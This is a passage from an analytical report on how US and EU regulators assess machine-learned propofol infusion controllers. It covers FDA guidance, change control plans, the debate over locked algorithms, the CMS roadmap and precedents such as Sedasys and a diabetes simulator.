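The FDA says plainly that its closed-loop guidance does not aim to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises developers to discuss the design and test plan of a learned controller with the agency before they apply, through a consultation process called Q-Submission. The guidance then asks for three things in an application:

- a description of the model, such as its architecture and implementation parameters
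- a description of its training, including the patients, how the data were collected and labelled, and how they were divided between training and testing
- an explanation of how the patients and methods represent those for whom the device is intended

These are sensible requests, but they suit image classifiers better than networks that choose doses. A policy trained by reinforcement learning depends just as much on its reward, which the guidance doesn't mention. Cai and colleagues' policy could receive the maximum reward for keeping a patient's pressure at 55 mmHg. A reviewer might not notice this even after learning the policy's architecture and which hospital supplied its records.

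The term "representative" is also hard to apply. Cai and colleagues excluded about four in five of the brain operations they collected because they lacked usable propofol records. They would have to show that the excluded patients did not differ in ways that affect dosing. For a policy trained in simulation, the population is a table of parameter ranges, and patients can fall within its age and weight ranges but respond to propofol quite differently. Even perfectly representative records would show the drug titration paradox, because they reflect how anaesthetists choose doses as well as how patients respond to them.

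When a controller without machine learning follows rules from a clinical study but applies them more often than the clinicians did, the FDA asks what difference the higher frequency makes. The same question applies to a learned policy that changes the propofol rate every five seconds after learning from anaesthetists who change it every 20 to 30 minutes.

The guidance also gives no specific recommendations on clinical studies, on the grounds that closed-loop devices vary too much. It refers manufacturers to general advice on pivotal trials and again recommends consultation. The number of patients, the comparison treatment and the outcomes are therefore open to negotiation. A manufacturer could propose a comparison with manual dosing, with time near the BIS target as the main outcome, although conventional loops already outperform manual dosing on that measure.

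Consultation has advantages, because a fixed list of tests written in 2023 would already look dated. But the discussions are usually confidential while a product is in development, so hospitals and other developers can't use one company's agreement with the agency to judge what testing is enough.

### Guidance on AI devices and planned changes

In January 2025 the FDA published a separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices of all kinds. The 67-page document covers a product from design to use, including risk, data and the user interface, according to the regulatory-affairs society RAPS. It would add much to the closed-loop guidance, particularly on managing data and monitoring performance after sale. It was still a draft when the FDA set its priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and the agency aims to finalise it within that year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance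 on AI, surgical robots next year*). Neither the draft nor the closed-loop guidance gives a test plan for a policy that controls an infusion.

The FDA is giving much of its attention to generative AI. In August it issued a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them (FDA, 2026), and it plans to draft guidance. A propofol policy that outputs a single number is a different kind of product, but advice on monitoring might also apply to it.

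Updates have long been a problem because American regulation assumes that a device will stay largely the same after approval, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and a significant change generally requires another submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for software that learns, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its application and the agency reviews them in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists similar guidance for devices in general among those due to be finalised.

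A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. For a propofol controller, a plan might look like this:

| Proposed change | Could a plan reasonably cover it? |
|---|---|
| retrain the detector of muscle artefacts on more recordings | yes, if the tests include patients who are really waking |
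| adjust the controller to a new version of the same brain index | perhaps, with new closed-loop tests |
| retrain the whole dosing policy | doubtful, since earlier patients may no longer count as evidence |
| extend use from adults to children | no, because it changes who the device is for |

The tests in the plan need careful wording, because a lower total can hide new failures. Suppose the old controller lets BIS fall dangerously low in 8 of 1,000 simulated patients, and a retrained one does so in 7. Five of those seven might be patients whom the old version kept safe. A manufacturer can find and investigate all five by simulating the same operation on each patient with both versions. A trial in people could not make this comparison, because each patient has the operation only once.

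Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to perform up to 2% worse than the version before it, ten updates could leave the controller 22% worse than the one the agency approved. The manufacturer should therefore compare every update with the approved version as well as with the previous one.

### Should the algorithm stay locked?

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same inputs until someone deliberately replaces it. A locked controller can still adapt to each patient, for example by using a fixed rule to estimate drug sensitivity from the readings so far. The dispute is about changing the rule itself between patients.

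The main argument for locking a controller is that evidence of its safety doesn't automatically apply to a retrained version. Anaesthetists also learn how a controller behaves and when to distrust it, so an update can make their experience misleading. After an accident, investigators need to know which version was running, which is easier if every hospital has the same one.

Continual learning from live operations would be particularly hard to defend because the new records would include the controller's own doses. If the controller regularly gave too little propofol to one group of patients, the records would contain few examples of the larger dose they needed, and retraining might reinforce the error.

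A locked controller can become less safe when a hospital switches opioids, treats more frail patients or buys monitors with a new index, because its inputs no longer mean what they did when it was locked. Locking also preserves known faults. The B. Braun pump that underdosed patients with a BMI above 30 contained no machine learning, and the right response was to correct its software. If a manufacturer has to wait months for permission to fix a fault it already understands in a learned controller, patients stay exposed to that fault in the meantime.

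The evidence supports locking the dosing policy during use and allowing deliberate, versioned updates. Narrow corrections could follow a pre-agreed plan, with a trial period in which the new version runs alongside the old one without controlling dosing. A retrained policy should normally go back to the regulator. Hospitals should also be able to return to the previous version, provided it still works with their monitors.

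### Europe and the November 2026 roadmap

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class. An independent body has to assess such a device before sale, and the manufacturer normally has to provide a clinical investigation. Neither the EU nor the United States has a specific test for a learned infusion policy.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI in devices that need independent assessment. These include risk management, suitable and representative training data, logging and human oversight. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system should understand the danger of automation bias. Manufacturers do not need a new assessment for changes they planned and described at the first one, an exemption similar to the American change plans. The requirements were due to cover medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025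 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and a month later it proposed to reduce the overlap with the device rules. On either timetable, the Act's requirements did not yet apply to a controller sold in late 2026.

In November 2026 the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, issued an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI and how to pay for it. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that it proposes a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness. AI would begin with lower-risk uses and gain autonomy as evidence accumulates. CMS acknowledges risks such as biased algorithms but wants them weighed against the delays and avoidable errors of present care.

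Comparing a learned controller with present care is reasonable, since manual dosing also harms patients. In anaesthesia, though, "today" could mean manual dosing or an existing PID loop, and a learned controller could be better than manual dosing but worse than the loop. It could also improve average outcomes while making rare accidents more common, and no affordable trial would detect the increase. A standard for a propofol controller would need to name the comparison treatment and set separate limits for awareness during anaesthesia and severe low blood pressure.

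The roadmap is unlikely to bring such a controller into use soon. Its proposed payments concern chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and the controller would still need FDA approval. Bettelheim also notes that greater automation raises unresolved questions about who is liable for mistakes. For a closed loop, one such question is who is liable when the controller makes an error and the anaesthetist has two minutes to catch it.

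### Lessons from earlier approvals

Four earlier technologies show how the FDA and the market have treated automated dosing and simulation.

| Technology | Function | Evidence | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCI pump | calculates an infusion from a drug model | long routine use in other countries | not approved |
| End-tidal control | adjusts inhaled anaesthetic from measured breath | trial of more than 200 people | approved in 2022 |
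| Sedasys | gives propofol for sedation during endoscopy | trial of 1,000 adults | approved in 2013, withdrawn in 2016 |
| UVA/Padova simulator | simulates people with type 1 diabetes | measurements of how people handle glucose and insulin | accepted in 2008 in place of animal tests |

Long use abroad has not been enough by itself to get TCI approved. Specialists on TopMedTalk's podcast blamed mainly the cost of an application. Pumps already in use elsewhere bring little new revenue, and propofol is a cheap generic drug. The drug's labelling may also be an obstacle, because Pfizer's label gives doses and infusion rates, while a TCI pump targets a concentration.

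End-tidal control was easier to justify because a trial can check directly whether the measured gas concentration reaches its target, and because the patient breathes out much of the drug when delivery stops. A propofol controller has neither advantage, and a trial of 200 patients would be too small to reveal rare harms from an incorrect reading of brain activity. The approval does show that the FDA will accept automatic control of an anaesthetic in principle.

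Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, is the closest precedent for automated propofol, though it did not control depth of anaesthesia in a closed loop. A clinician chose the dose for lighter sedation. The machine monitored breathing and oxygen, prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and reduced or stopped the infusion when it detected trouble. Its automation mostly reduced the dose, which is safer than increasing it when the main danger is that a patient stops breathing. The FDA refused approval in 2010 but granted it in 2013 for healthy adults, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. These conditions reduced the savings that hospitals could expect, and the company later withdrew the machine because of poor sales.

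The diabetes simulator is the most encouraging precedent. The accepted version contained 300 virtual people: 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. It could replace animal testing before human trials of insulin controllers, but not the trials themselves. Everyone could also use the same virtual patients, so a regulator could compare controllers fairly.

Anaesthesia appears to have no simulator with the same standing. A useful one would have to reproduce BIS, blood pressure, the effects of opioids and surgery, and faulty readings, with independent data to support each. Whoever maintained it should withhold some virtual patients from developers. Otherwise companies would train their policies on the same patients used to test them, and a good score would again show only that a policy worked in the simulator it was trained on.

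### Evidence for a learned infusion controller

The next table lists the main ways a learned controller could fail and the American guidance that applies to each. The middle column combines the closed-loop guidance with the rules on changes and consists mostly of recommendations.

| Failure | Evidence the FDA now asks for | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| The patient responds differently from those in training | tests across and within patients, including worst cases; independent validation of the simulator; a description of how training patients represent intended ones | which groups to hold out; how many simulated patients; the acceptable error in the worst 1%; how to review the reward |
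| The brain signal is wrong | sensor accuracy and delay under surgical conditions; tests with artefacts and lost signals; dose constraints and fallback modes | how long a false reading the system must withstand; how to validate an index that is itself learned; which fallback is safest for propofol |
| An update makes the controller less safe | a new submission for a significant change, or tests under a plan agreed in advance | whether a plan can cover a retrained dosing policy; how much old clinical evidence still counts; when to return to an earlier version |
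| The anaesthetist takes over too late | human-factors tests of whether users recognise danger and respond; training; logs of faults and interventions | the maximum response time; the acceptable share of missed faults; how to test attention after months of uneventful use |
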